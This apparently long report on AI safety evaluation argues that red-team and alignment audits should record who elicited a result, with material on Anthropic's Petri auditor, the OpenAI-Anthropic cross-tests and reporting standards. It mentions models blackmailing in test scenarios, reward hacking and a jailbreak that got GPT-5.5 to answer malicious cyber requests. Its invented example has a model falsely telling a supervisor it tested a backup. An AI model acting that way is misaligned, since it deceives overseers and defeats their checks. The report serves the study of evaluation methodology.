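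The claim is too strong for a single clear failure. If a transcript shows a model giving accurate directions for something dangerous, the model failed whatever the attacker had been told to do. The claim is also too strong for a comparison of several models within one exercise, where the same instructions applied to all of them. Even a percentage on its own is informative. In this experiment, the averages for different kinds of instructions ranged from about 14% to 22%, so a reader without the instructions could still have distinguished these models from one that gave in 60% of the time.

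The experiment also does not show how instructions affect people, because no human testers took part. A person may skim a long document or ignore a definition that seems obvious, and someone with relevant experience may not need an example. The model also lacked material that the original testers had. The South Korean instructions referred to a card of strategy hints, but the rewritten version contained only a placeholder for the card. Feffer and colleagues present the simulations as a reason to run studies with people rather than a substitute for them.

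Using only Gemini as the judge leaves another gap. A different judge might have produced quite different rates, as the paper acknowledges. It might also have changed the apparent effect of the instructions, if some of them led to attacks whose results Gemini was more likely to count as successes. In one of the printed examples, instructions about reproducing a long passage from a novel led the attacker to request a short poem about a hacker. A judge has to decide whether a good poem is a success, using criteria that a person wrote.

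Redrafting instructions takes almost no effort and is a good way to find faults, and Feffer and colleagues recommend it to teams that find too few harms. But a team that redrafts until the success rate rises is in the same position as someone who writes a blackmail scenario, and readers need to know about the earlier drafts.

### How Petri works

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is one of the best-known automated testers. The name stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. An audit with Petri has three stages:

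1. A researcher writes seed instructions in ordinary language, describing a situation and what to look for.
2. An auditor model makes a plan and carries it out. It can write the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation), play the user, invent tools and make up their results. If an approach fails, it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another. With some targets it can also write the beginning of the target's reply.
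3. A judge model scores the transcripts on qualities such as deception and sycophancy, and picks out the most worrying ones for people to read.

Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool is now a collaboration between Meridian Labs and AISI's red team and comes with more than 170 seeds.

The auditor improvises like a human red-teamer, but the seed sets its direction. In one of its first uses of Petri, Anthropic studied whether models report wrongdoing they discover at a fictional company. The researchers changed one feature of the scenario at a time and found that the results depended heavily on how much freedom the system prompt gave the model and on whether the company's leaders were involved in the wrongdoing. Some models tried to report harmless acts, such as dumping clean water into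 the ocean. A user who ran only the original seed would have seen a high rate of whistleblowing without learning how much of it resulted from the seed author's choices.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes how its staff write seeds. They think of many possible behaviours, draft instructions, try them on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. They sometimes include an older model that misbehaves more readily, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to check that a seed can produce the behaviour. This is a sensible way to build a sensitive test, but it means the final seeds are the ones that worked on the models the staff chose. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly elicit each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", so readers should mainly compare models with one another.

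Later edits to the seeds changed what the audits found. To make scenarios look less like tests, Anthropic added names, places and background, removed phrases implying that nobody was watching, and moved temptations to later in the conversation. It also added a classifier that checks the auditor's messages and asks for a rewrite if one seems unrealistic. Together, these changes reduced how often Claude models mentioned being tested, with a median drop of 47.3%. Several models also took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, but after reading the transcripts, the researchers concluded that some models had missed the temptation. Someone who compared audits from before and after the changes could therefore wrongly conclude that the model tested later was better behaved.

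#### What the logs preserve

A full Petri log is a better record of the elicitor than almost any human red-team has produced. It can include the seed, the auditor's messages and the target's replies, even from conversations that the auditor abandoned, whereas a human tester's failed openings often go unrecorded. The documentation also treats the auditor, target and judge as separate settings, so it is clear which model did which job.

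Anthropic's published example transcripts leave out some of the auditor's set-up turns and show only one branch of each conversation. This makes them easier to read, but a reader can't tell whether the target model misbehaved on the first attempt or the tenth. A log of the finished audit also leaves out earlier drafts of the seed instructions and their author's expectations.

Secondhand accounts can also confuse seeds with runs. In *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic ran 181 seeds once with each of two auditors, which gave 362 transcripts per target. *Petri*, a page of notes on a later Anthropic system card, describes a fixed set of "362 seed scenarios". The two figures may refer to different versions, but 362 is twice 181, so the notes probably count each seed twice. The difference matters because running a seed again with another auditor doesn't add a new situation.

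The number of situations tested still depends on human work. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, which summarises Anthropic's larger internal audit, reports 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 handwritten scenario descriptions. If a few people wrote most of the descriptions, the audit could be as concentrated as the 2022 crowdworker dataset. Recording the author's initials beside each description would be enough to check this.

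### Changing the auditor model

Two auditor models can follow the same seed differently, as two interviewers can with the same list of topics. The most direct evidence comes from *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), which used several auditors and targets in Petri and found that results varied significantly between auditor-target pairs. In the most extreme case, audits by GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.5 produced widely different rates of compliance with harmful requests for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The paper recommends trying several auditors before starting a full study.

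If the effect depends on the pair of auditor and target, changing the auditor can reverse the ranking of the targets. The analysis of Anthropic's crowdworkers assumed that a good attacker is equally good against every model. This result suggests that the assumption can fail badly for automated testers, though one large disagreement doesn't show how often it does.

Many studies can't detect the problem because they use only one auditor. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) used GPT-5.5 as both auditor and judge in 1,500 audits of each version of its target model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for both roles. Both papers name the model, which is more than many human red-teams report about their testers. But a model in both roles scores conversations it steered, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did, and any quirk in how it classifies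 harm can affect both the questions and the scores.

Anthropic reduced this risk in *Petri 2.0* by using two auditors, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, and three judges from different developers, which gave 1,086 scores per target. Its charts average all these scores, which makes the overall score less dependent on any one model but also hides disagreements between models. A target that scores 0.1 with one auditor and 0.5 with the other gets the same average as one that scores 0.3 with both, although researchers should reread the transcripts in the first case. Anthropic could publish a separate score for each auditor without any new runs.

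The auditor's name alone isn't a complete description either, because the same model behaves differently with different material. In tests of coding assistants, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases. A judge then compared each audit with a transcript of real use and chose the more realistic of the two. It chose the audit 4.6% of the time without the extra material and 32.8% of the time with it. (If it could not tell them apart, it would choose the audit about half the time.)

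More realistic audits may find less. *Audit tools of the trade* found no consistent benefit from giving auditors extra resources, and suggests that these may make an auditor less inventive. In one scenario about reward hacking (completing a task in letter but not in spirit), providing transcripts increased the behaviour. Follow-up experiments traced most of the increase to an abstract included with the transcripts, and the increase disappeared when the researchers presented reward hacking in another way. A log that listed only "GPT-5.6, seed 14" would omit both the resources given to the auditor and the way reward hacking was presented.

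Conversation length is another such setting. *Alignment Forecasting* allowed up to 30 turns. An effect did not appear in a shallower set of audits, and the paper suggests, but did not test, that short conversations rarely put enough sustained pressure on a model to bring out a tendency learned in training.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's public models. Both relaxed some external safeguards to allow the tests. The exercise was a rare case of two expert teams examining the same models with different tools, and both teams warned against treating the results as a ranking. OpenAI (2025) wrote that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons", because the companies differed in their access to the models and each knew its own models much better.

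One of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model keeps to its system prompt when a user pushes it to do something else. Human red-teamers had developed the user's messages by working with particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them unchanged to Claude. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 did slightly better than OpenAI's o3. OpenAI noted that this was to be expected because the prompts targeted its own models' weaknesses, and Claude may have others that nobody had looked for. Although the replay was automated, the results still depended on which models the red-teamers had practised on.

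The scoring had a different bias. On a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards), Claude scored slightly below OpenAI's reasoning models. OpenAI read many of the failures by hand and concluded that most of the gap came from errors by its automated grader, which often failed a reply that steered the user towards something legitimate instead of refusing bluntly. In one example, a landlord wanted a polite way to conceal his prejudice against certain tenants. Sonnet 4 passed because it refused, while Opus 4 was marked as failing because it told him to apply the same lawful criteria to everyone. These errors affected every model but were more common for the two Claude models. If OpenAI had published only the scores, readers would have mistaken what were mostly grading errors for a weakness in Claude.

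Anthropic used an early form of the automated auditing that became Petri. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, a summary of its report, notes that both the auditor and the scoring relied on Claude, and that the set-up may have put OpenAI's reasoning models at a disadvantage. One of the auditor's techniques was to write the start of the target's reply, which it could not do with OpenAI's models. VentureBeat quoted a passage in which Anthropic also pointed out the "degrees of freedom" in designing scenarios.

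Even so, the summary reports that o3 was better aligned than Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 on most measures, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini behaved more worryingly than comparable Claude models, especially in cooperating with harmful requests. The o3 result is more persuasive than if OpenAI had designed the test, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to favour o3. But a developer's tools don't necessarily favour its own models. Anthropic had refined its scenarios on Claude, so they may have been particularly good at finding Claude's faults, as OpenAI's replayed prompts were at finding faults in OpenAI's models.

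Each company had results for both families of models, but the exercise could not separate the effect of the model from the effect of the tester. OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's mostly measured different things, so a difference between their findings could come from the behaviour tested, the tools or the people who built the tools. Testing every model for one behaviour, such as compliance with harmful requests, with both companies' tools would have shown whether each company's method was harder on its own models. OpenAI concluded that more standardised tools would make future exercises easier, and that independent evaluators such as AISI could help provide them. Shared tools would make the scores easier to compare, but if both companies used the same seeds and auditor, they would also miss the same problems.

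## What reporting standards ask about the tester

Since 2025, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to standardise evaluators' reports as well as their tools. Most of the guidance concerns the model, the questions and the settings. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) deals most directly with the evaluators. It proposes that every audit, meaning an organisation's systematic evaluation of a model, should come with a card that describes the auditors, their resources and their ties to the developer. The card can be a separate document or a section of an existing report, and the auditor can be the developer itself.

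### Who the auditors are

Staufer and colleagues based the card on 25 earlier papers and on interviews with people who design, run or use evaluations. They then scored 20 reports on advanced models, published between 2023 and 2025, by how fully each covered the items on the card. A report received 0 for no information, 1 for minimal and 2 for comprehensive.

| Feature | Examples of what the card asks | Average score (0–2) |
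|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | What relevant expertise do the auditors have? Whose perspectives do they represent? | 0.75 |
| Scope | Which version did they test, and for which risks? | 1.25 |
| Method | How did they test it, and what do the scores mean? | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | How much time, computing power and access did they have? | 0.35 |
| Integrity | Who selected them, how did their pay work, and what ties do they have to the developer? | 0.15 |
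| Review | Who checked the work, and where can readers send corrections? | 1.10 |

Twelve reports gave the auditors' expertise, but only three gave their background, such as their track record or positionality. Health researchers who complete COREQ also report their credentials more often than their assumptions. The integrity score of 0.15 comes from three reports that received one point each, and these mostly described contracts with people who had done the same tasks as the model for comparison, rather than with the auditors.

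Outside evaluators scored no better than developers. Seven of the 20 reports came from METR, Apollo Research and government institutes. Averaging the published scores gives 0.57 for auditor identity in those seven reports and 0.85 in the 13 from developers. All seven scored 0 for integrity. The sample is too small to show that outside evaluators generally disclose less, but the omissions matter more in their reports because readers trust an outside evaluation largely for its independence.

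The scores measure disclosure, not quality. For example, a report could receive a 2 for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why. A team of beginners that described itself fully would outscore a team of experts that didn't. Staufer and colleagues scored the reports by hand and don't report how often two scorers agreed, so small differences between reports mean little.

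The interviews suggest why reports leave the auditors out. Someone who develops evaluations at an AI company cited a lack of time and a belief that the technical details are enough to show an evaluation's quality. Three others said that people currently judge evaluators informally, by their reputation and earlier work. This may work while everyone in the field knows each other, but Staufer and colleagues expect it to work less well as the number of evaluators grows.

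The card has no question about what the auditors expected to find, how many drafts they discarded or which auditor held which conversation. Even if Anthropic had completed the card perfectly for the blackmail study, readers might not have learned how many versions of the scenario the company had tried. The card also lets auditors describe their backgrounds as anonymous totals, which readers can't connect to any one tester's results.

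### What later documents require

The later documents cover different kinds of test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what developers should report about chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions. Developers of general-purpose models can use the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter covers the reports they submit to the regulator.

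Two documents from 2026 advise outside evaluators: OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* and *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the EU. AISI announced *Best Practice* in July, together with related posts by network members. Of these posts, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* covers disclosure in the most detail. The network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and refers evaluators to it for more detail on most steps.

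| Document | People | Instructions and set-up | Revisions | Conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Human graders, and people whose results serve as a comparison | Elicitation techniques and grading process | Results under alternative conditions, but no log of drafts | No item |
| EU Code (third draft) | Auditors' expertise and background | Scope, method and resources | No log among the items Staufer and colleagues list | A check for outside auditors, but no statement in the report |
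| OpenAI's playbook | No item on the evaluators | Tools, software, budget and elicitation methods | Changes of set-up between evaluations | No item |
| Network guidance, building on NIST AI 800-2 | Human judgements used to check automated scoring | Prompts, settings and full logs | Every change, its reason and its effect | No item |
| Canadian post | Instructions given to human raters | Method, data and model settings | No log of drafts | The evaluator's relationship with the developer |

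The EU row follows Staufer and colleagues' analysis of the March 2025 draft. They score the EU as requiring disclosure about integrity, but their appendix explains that developers did not have to include it in the report itself. According to the network, Appendix 3 of the Code's safety chapter requires evaluations to be reproducible. To meet that requirement, evaluators would almost certainly have to keep their instructions, but they would not have to record who wrote them.

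#### People who score and people who elicit

Under STREAM, a developer should describe the human graders, report how often they agreed, and explain how it recruited the people whose results it compares with the model's. STREAM covers the prompt writers only indirectly, through the description of elicitation techniques. This is reasonable for a benchmark, because fixed questions leave the tester little discretion, as NORC found with its Cleveland questionnaire. Anyone adapting STREAM for red-teaming would need to add reporting on the testers.

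Other parts of STREAM would transfer well. Under STREAM, developers should state which results would indicate a dangerous capability and which would rule it out. They should also give conditions that would prove their conclusions wrong, and report whether they registered those conditions in advance. A dated prediction in a reflexive memo has a similar purpose. Developers should also report notable disagreements about what the results mean, which a single overall conclusion would hide.

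OpenAI's playbook concentrates on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and opportunities to retry. OpenAI has good evidence that the harness matters. In one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so a score would be hard to interpret without knowing the budget.

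But people also had a large effect on the results in OpenAI's own examples. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers disqualified successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut, the estimate fell to about six hours. OpenAI wants reports to show which successes evaluators disqualified and why, but it doesn't ask who made the decision or whether a second reviewer agreed. Readers need to know both when a judgement can halve the headline result.

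AISI's expert red-teamers found a single method that got GPT-5.5 to answer all the malicious cybersecurity requests OpenAI had supplied. They then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a harness that applied the method repeatedly. A beginner could run the harness, but readers can't tell from a description of it how much expertise it took to find the method. OpenAI recommends matching the test to the attacker that the safeguards are supposed to stop. Readers can check that match only if they know something about the testers' skill and experience.

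OpenAI also gives outside evaluators advice on getting the best performance from its models and asks them to run at least one baseline through Codex. This is sensible, because outsiders might otherwise underestimate a model they don't know well. It also means the developer helps decide how outsiders elicit the behaviour. The playbook lists "elicitation guidance" among the evidence to report for claims about a model's strongest performance, and a full record would include who wrote that guidance.

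#### Recording every revision

The network's guidance has the clearest rule on revisions. Evaluators who adjust a prompt, a setting or a scoring rule should write down what they changed, why, and how the change affected the results. They should also keep the settings they discarded and label each log, so that no one mistakes a trial run for the final test. Anthropic's article on the blackmail scenario does not include such a log.

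The guidance also separates the questions that evaluators use to improve a prompt from those they use for the published result. As a starting point, it suggests two to five questions for exploration, 70 to 80% for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final evaluation. With 100 questions, an evaluator might explore with three, tune with 75 and report the result on the remaining 22. This keeps a prompt that happens to suit the tuning questions from gaining an unfair advantage in the published score, but the margin of error on 22 questions is about twice as wide as on 100 (√(100/22) ≈ 2.1).

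An author who wrote 20 fictional scenarios could use 15 to develop a way of presenting them, then report the rate of misbehaviour on the other five, without having looked at the results for those five earlier. This would show whether the presentation also produced misbehaviour in scenarios that the author had not used to refine it. An author with only one scenario can't do this, because there is no second scenario to test on.

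However, the network's guidance excludes red-teaming, propensity tests and tests of agents, though it notes that many of its practices apply to agent tests. The crowdworkers' attacks, the TaskRabbit run, the blackmail scenario and Petri's audits fall outside its main scope. The network explains that new evaluators will probably start with automated capability tests, and that it may cover other kinds later. That is a practical place to start, but people who design propensity tests often have more freedom to choose the situation, so a log of their choices would be even more useful.

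OpenAI's playbook has a similar gap. It covers claims about what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how it compares with other models, but a footnote leaves open how outsiders should evaluate misalignment or propensity. OpenAI's reason is that a harness that supports longer tasks may also change which kinds of unintended behaviour appear. I think this is a reason to develop special methods for such tests, but not to delay keeping a log. An author can record a change to a fictional email as easily as a change to a benchmark prompt.

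#### Uncertainty about testers

The Canadian institute recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, and the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%. The institute describes this as the range to expect if evaluators repeated the test with different but similar questions. The range doesn't account for a change of testers.

For a multiple-choice test with fixed prompts, that omission probably makes little difference. But if five red-teamers had held 20 conversations each, the interval could be much too narrow, for the same reason that Anthropic's 38,961 attacks contained far less information than that many independent attacks would have. An evaluator could follow the Canadian advice and still leave out a major source of uncertainty. None of the documents in the table has an item for results broken down by tester.

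#### What practitioners want

Practitioners' priorities may help explain these omissions. Ji and Shea-Blymyer's 17 interviewees wanted four things in every report, and a description of the tester was not one of them. People can often repair a model without knowing who found the fault.

From their interviews, Ji and Shea-Blymyer also found that the threat model and the organisation in which a red-teaming exercise takes place are the main things that shape it. The practitioners' list includes the threat model but not the organisational context. Testers could describe that context under method, but busy testers will probably leave it out if the report template has no explicit place for it. The context might include a product team that wants to release the model on Friday or a manager who counts only certain harms, and neither would appear in a transcript.

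### Does AEF-1 belong here?

AEF-1 is a standard for independent evaluations, published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. Transluce, which founded and chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 on its *Governance* page as "a standard and checklist". The standard's full title refers to "minimum operating conditions", so it concerns how an evaluation should work more than what testers should write down. It is relevant here mainly for its rules on conflicts of interest, which most of the other documents neglect.

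In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) severely criticises those rules, arguing that the employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard requires evaluators to disclose ownership by a competitor of the developer but does not expressly rule out a competitor's control, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his invented example, a man leaves an AI company, gives his shares to his sister and founds an evaluation organisation with money from his father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a well-paid job there.

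Bak-Coleman is mainly concerned with who should count as independent. It is easier to record the facts and let readers decide. Evaluators could report their previous employment, current job offers, relatives at the company and sources of funding before anyone agrees which of these should disqualify them. Disclosure wouldn't stop the job offer from influencing the man in the example, but readers would know to look for a second evaluation.

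His point about future access is harder to deal with. An evaluator may soften a finding for fear that the developer will not invite them back, and almost every outsider who needs a developer's cooperation has that incentive. Two of Staufer and colleagues' interviewees noted that developers grant outsiders access voluntarily. Stating that the developer can refuse access next time wouldn't help readers choose between evaluators, because it would be true of nearly all of them. Reporting whether the developer could read or change the findings before publication would be more useful.

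In September 2026, more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about outside evaluators who work inside AI companies. Its conditions include full editorial control for the evaluators, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depends on the findings. The signatories also want evaluators to be open about their methods, access and the terms of the evaluation. From those terms, readers could learn a good deal about the pressure on an organisation, but less about the individual who held a particular conversation.

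The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about evaluators' qualifications and independence.

### The case against fuller disclosure

#### Security

The Canadian institute warns that publishing a full account of how testers got around a model's safeguards would give attackers a step-by-step guide. Questions about weapons can themselves contain dangerous information. Publication can also spoil a test, because developers may later train models on the published material, intentionally or not. The institute suggests withholding a large proportion of the questions to limit that problem.

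These are good reasons to withhold some prompts, but they apply much less to facts about the testers. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that the testers included two chemists, worked for three weeks at an hourly rate and revised their instructions 14 times. If an organisation omits everything about its testers on security grounds, it should explain which fact would help an attacker.

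Evaluators can also share different amounts with different readers. The Canadian institute distinguishes between the developer, who needs the details to fix the fault, trusted bodies such as governments, and the public. For datasets that are too dangerous to release, it recommends publishing how the evaluators created and checked them, perhaps with harmless examples. Feffer and colleagues similarly suggest that a team that can't publish its red-teaming instructions can still describe their length, their definitions, whether they included examples, and the other properties on the paper's list.

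McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from it. How much this helps depends on what the statement covers. For example, the institute could state that it read all 300 prompts, that 40 of them supplied part of the answer, and that the published success rate excluded those 40 (the figures are invented). That would be much more useful to readers than "We reviewed the method and found it appropriate." Readers would still have to trust the institute, so the statement should also disclose any ties the institute has to the developer.

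#### Confidentiality

Developers also want to protect trade secrets and unreleased products, and often require outside evaluators to sign non-disclosure agreements. Staufer and colleagues accept that auditors may have to redact some information. Their card includes a question about contractual restrictions, which auditors can usually answer in general terms without revealing the secret. OpenAI's list of details for future standards is "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". That exception would be easier to accept if evaluators had to list what they withheld and who decided to withhold it.

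*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists terms that an agreement might include, among them rules for storing, deleting or reviewing an evaluator's notes, or for placing them in escrow with a neutral party. It warns that too much control by the developer could damage the evaluator's independence or credibility. Suppose a tester notes that a manager discouraged a line of questioning. If the developer then deletes the note, the final record will look as if the tester never thought of the questions. With escrow, an auditor could later see the original note, and the developer could still keep its secrets from the public.

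#### Cost

Documentation takes time away from testing. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that this could be a serious burden for small organisations and urgent evaluations. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, add that checklists duplicate work and that few evaluators have adopted this kind of documentation. They therefore built a system that collects most of its information automatically from existing sources.

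Their results show that even technical reports leave out a lot. Across more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models, 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. In paired reports by developers and outsiders, the developers filled in none of the relevant fields and the outsiders filled in 16.6%. If evaluators leave out settings that are already in their software, they will probably leave many blanks on a longer form about themselves.

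Automatic collection solves only part of this problem, because it can't retrieve information that nobody published. Reuel and colleagues deliberately left most decisions made during the work out of the cards, including commitments before a test, pilot runs and changes partway through. They feared that requiring unpublished details would discourage people from using the cards, and left such decisions to other systems, such as preregistration. But these decisions are among the details that readers of the blackmail study and the TaskRabbit run most needed.

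The easiest way to collect these details is to save them during the work. Software can give each tester a number, keep every draft and record the time of each change without anyone filling in a form. Testers then have to write down only what software can't record, including their expectations, their reasons for a change and their ties to the developer. McCaslin and colleagues also argue that a common standard saves time, because teams under commercial pressure no longer have to decide from scratch what to report.

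Researchers can also treat a shared template as a formality, as some did when answering COREQ. The Canadian institute cautions that rigid reporting rules may encourage gaming. AISI reports that participants at a meeting of the international network did not settle how flexible templates should be or what evaluators should share.

A completed form also doesn't prove that its answers are true. Staufer and colleagues reply that other fields have the same problem and deal with it through formal scrutiny and occasional legal action. If an evaluator declares in writing that nobody on the team had worked for the developer, a journalist, a rival or a court can check that claim.

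## A record of the elicitor, field by field

A form is worth filling in only if the answers change how someone reads the result, and the cases so far suggest which answers would have.

### The missing fact in each case

| Case | Elicitor | Fact that readers lacked | What they could not judge without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2022 attacks | Crowdworkers | Each worker's knowledge of the topic | Whether a technical answer that a worker counted as harmful would have been any use |
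| The TaskRabbit run | A researcher who intervened | The hint, which OpenAI's summary left out | How much of the plan was the model's |
| The blackmail tests | The authors of a scenario | The discarded drafts and their results | Whether the blackmail needs special conditions |
| Interviews with Claude Opus 4 | Interviewers from Eleos | The prompts behind its opposite descriptions of itself | Whether an interviewer supplied the answer |
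| Anthropic's automated audits | A program and the people who wrote its seeds | Who wrote which seed, and what the earlier drafts found | How many people's ideas the audit tested |

Most of these facts had probably been on somebody's computer. The scenario authors and the interviewers needed only to save what they had typed and pass it on. But Anthropic could have learned what the crowdworkers knew only by asking them. The TaskRabbit case shows that the most important entries have to go into the summary as well as the full file.

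### The fields

No published standard includes all of the fields below. I compiled them from these cases and kept only those whose answers would let a reader conclude something.

| Field | What it contains | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A code, such as T-07, that stays with one person across sessions and projects | How many people produced the result, and how much it varies between them |
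| Relevant expertise | Knowledge of the subject, and experience of attacking models | Who else could get the same result |
| Employer and interests | Who pays the tester, ties to the developer or a rival, pending job offers | Whether the tester gains from a particular outcome |
| Instructions and incentives | The full text, any coaching, pay and bonuses | What the tester had no reason to look for |
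| Time and attempts | Hours, number of attempts, the rule for giving up | How much effort the behaviour takes to draw out |
| Expected result | A dated prediction from before the first attempt | Whether the result surprised the person who designed the test |
| Interventions | Every hint, edit and override, with the text it replaced | Which words and choices were the model's |
| Abandoned lines | Discarded drafts and conversations, with their results | Whether the behaviour appears widely or only in one set-up |
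| Judge of success | Who or what scored the replies, by which rule, and how often a second judge agreed | Whether a rate reflects the model or the scoring |

An automated tester needs three more.

| Field | What it contains | What a reader can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version and settings of the automated tester | Whether a change of tester could explain a change in results |
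| Prompts | Its standing instructions, its seeds and any material it received | What it was likely to miss |
| Human author | The code of the person who wrote each prompt | How many people's ideas the test covers |

Time and number of attempts are easy to report and change the meaning of a success rate. Participants in Kim and colleagues' study of prejudice against provincial universities averaged 4.1 attempts and 2.6 successes in their 45-minute sessions, or about one success every 17 minutes. This gives a developer some idea of how long the safeguards hold against a motivated user. Kim and colleagues also put 14 of the 82 attempts in a separate "ambiguous" category, so readers can see how the classification of those attempts affects the result. The success rate is 63% if they count as failures and 80% if they count as successes.

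The record should describe the judge as fully as the tester. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analyses scores that human reviewers gave to recordings of an AI agent at work. Differences between fortnightly batches, including any changes to the agent, explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. Reviewers differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether an event had happened, such as the video freezing. A single correction for leniency would not work, because the same reviewer could be strict on graded items and lenient on serious faults. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers, and treats each new version of an automated judge as a new reviewer. The AI Security Institute's *LLM judges on trial* describes a statistical framework that estimates an automated judge's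 reliability in the same analysis that answers the main research question.

I left out the tester's name, age, gender, ethnicity, religion and job title because in most tests a reader couldn't use them. Hate speech tests are an exception, and given what *STAR* found, their records should include the judges' group membership. I also left out any general statement that the team reflected on its biases, since every team can write one.

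### An invented example

Suppose an evaluation company publishes this finding: "In 18 of 30 runs, the model told its supervisor that it had tested a backup when it had not." Most readers would conclude that the model lies about its work 60% of the time. The full record (also invented) follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | T-07, who wrote the scenario and played the supervisor |
| Relevant expertise | Nine years as a systems administrator, about 200 hours of red-teaming |
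| Employer and interests | Contractor to the evaluation company, which the model's developer pays a fixed fee. No shares in the developer, no job offer from it |
| Instructions and incentives | "Find out whether the model misreports its own work." Hourly pay, plus a bonus for each confirmed type of failure |
| Time and attempts | 22 hours over four days, 74 runs. No rule for stopping |
| Expected result | 3 March, 09:10, before the first run: "False reports in fewer than 1 in 10 runs. If the test fails, I think it will just say so." |
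| Interventions | None in drafts 1 and 2. In draft 3, when the first report was vague (14 of 30 runs), T-07 wrote: "Yes or no, did you test it?" The model falsely answered yes in 13 |
| Abandoned lines | Draft 1, testing tool works: 0 false reports in 20 runs. Draft 2, tool returns an error: 2 in 24. Draft 3 adds an inspector who is waiting for the result |
| Judge of success | T-07 scored every run. T-12, who gets no bonus, rescored 15 of the 30 without seeing T-07's scores and agreed on 13. In the other two, T-12 saw an honest mistake |

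An auditor would first separate the 18 false reports by whether T-07 had demanded a yes or no. Thirteen came after that demand, so the model made a false report without it in only five of 30 runs, or 17%. The rate in draft 2 was 8%, and with so few runs chance could easily explain the difference, so the inspector may have had no effect. Without the entry on interventions, the auditor would have concluded that the inspector raised the rate from 8% to 60%.

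The bonus gave T-07 a reason to continue after 44 mostly honest runs and to score doubtful replies as failures. In both disagreements with T-12, T-07 scored a failure and T-12 did not, so the auditor would ask T-12 to score the remaining 15 runs. The prediction counts slightly in T-07's favour, because it was about right for the first two drafts and somebody determined to show that the model lies would probably have predicted a higher figure.

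Other entries make the finding more worrying. The result did not depend on T-07's nine years of experience, because any impatient manager can demand a yes or no. The auditor would report that the model seldom gives a false report unprompted, but usually gives one to a supervisor who insists on a short answer. This is more useful to the developer than "60%" because it identifies what to fix. It also needs another test, because T-07 pressed the model only when its first report was vague, and it may have been most likely to give a false report under pressure in those runs. Asking the question in randomly chosen runs would show whether it was.

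### Who sees what

A record this detailed could embarrass testers or help attackers, so different readers should get different parts of it.

| Level | Readers | Contents | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public summary | Anyone | Number of testers, their expertise and interests in general terms, attempts, drafts, interventions, judging, and a list of what the organisation withheld | Merged categories, so that nobody stands out |
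| Auditor's file | The auditor and, where the law provides for it, a regulator | Transcripts, drafts, memos and instructions, with codes in place of names | Accounts that expire, and a log of who opened what |
| Sealed identity key | Nobody, unless a condition agreed in advance arises | The name behind each code | A neutral keeper outside the developer and the evaluation company |

The first two levels follow *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes that third-party auditors use confidential information to check AI companies' safety claims. The company's board would receive the full report, and the public would receive a summary with the auditor's statement that it is fair. In the backup example, a fair summary would have to mention the 13 false answers that followed T-07's question.

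The auditor also needs enough access to notice when something is missing. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors accept most of what the company tells them, so they probably wouldn't notice if it left out the 44 earlier runs. At the next level, auditors rely mainly on direct evidence and can detect cherry-picked results. The paper very roughly estimates that such an audit costs $1 million or more, compared with $300,000 to $600,000 for the lowest level. Complete files should make the more thorough audit cheaper, since the auditor would spend less time reconstructing what happened. The paper recommends that auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion if a company refuses access without a good reason, and auditors could treat an unexplained blank field the same way.

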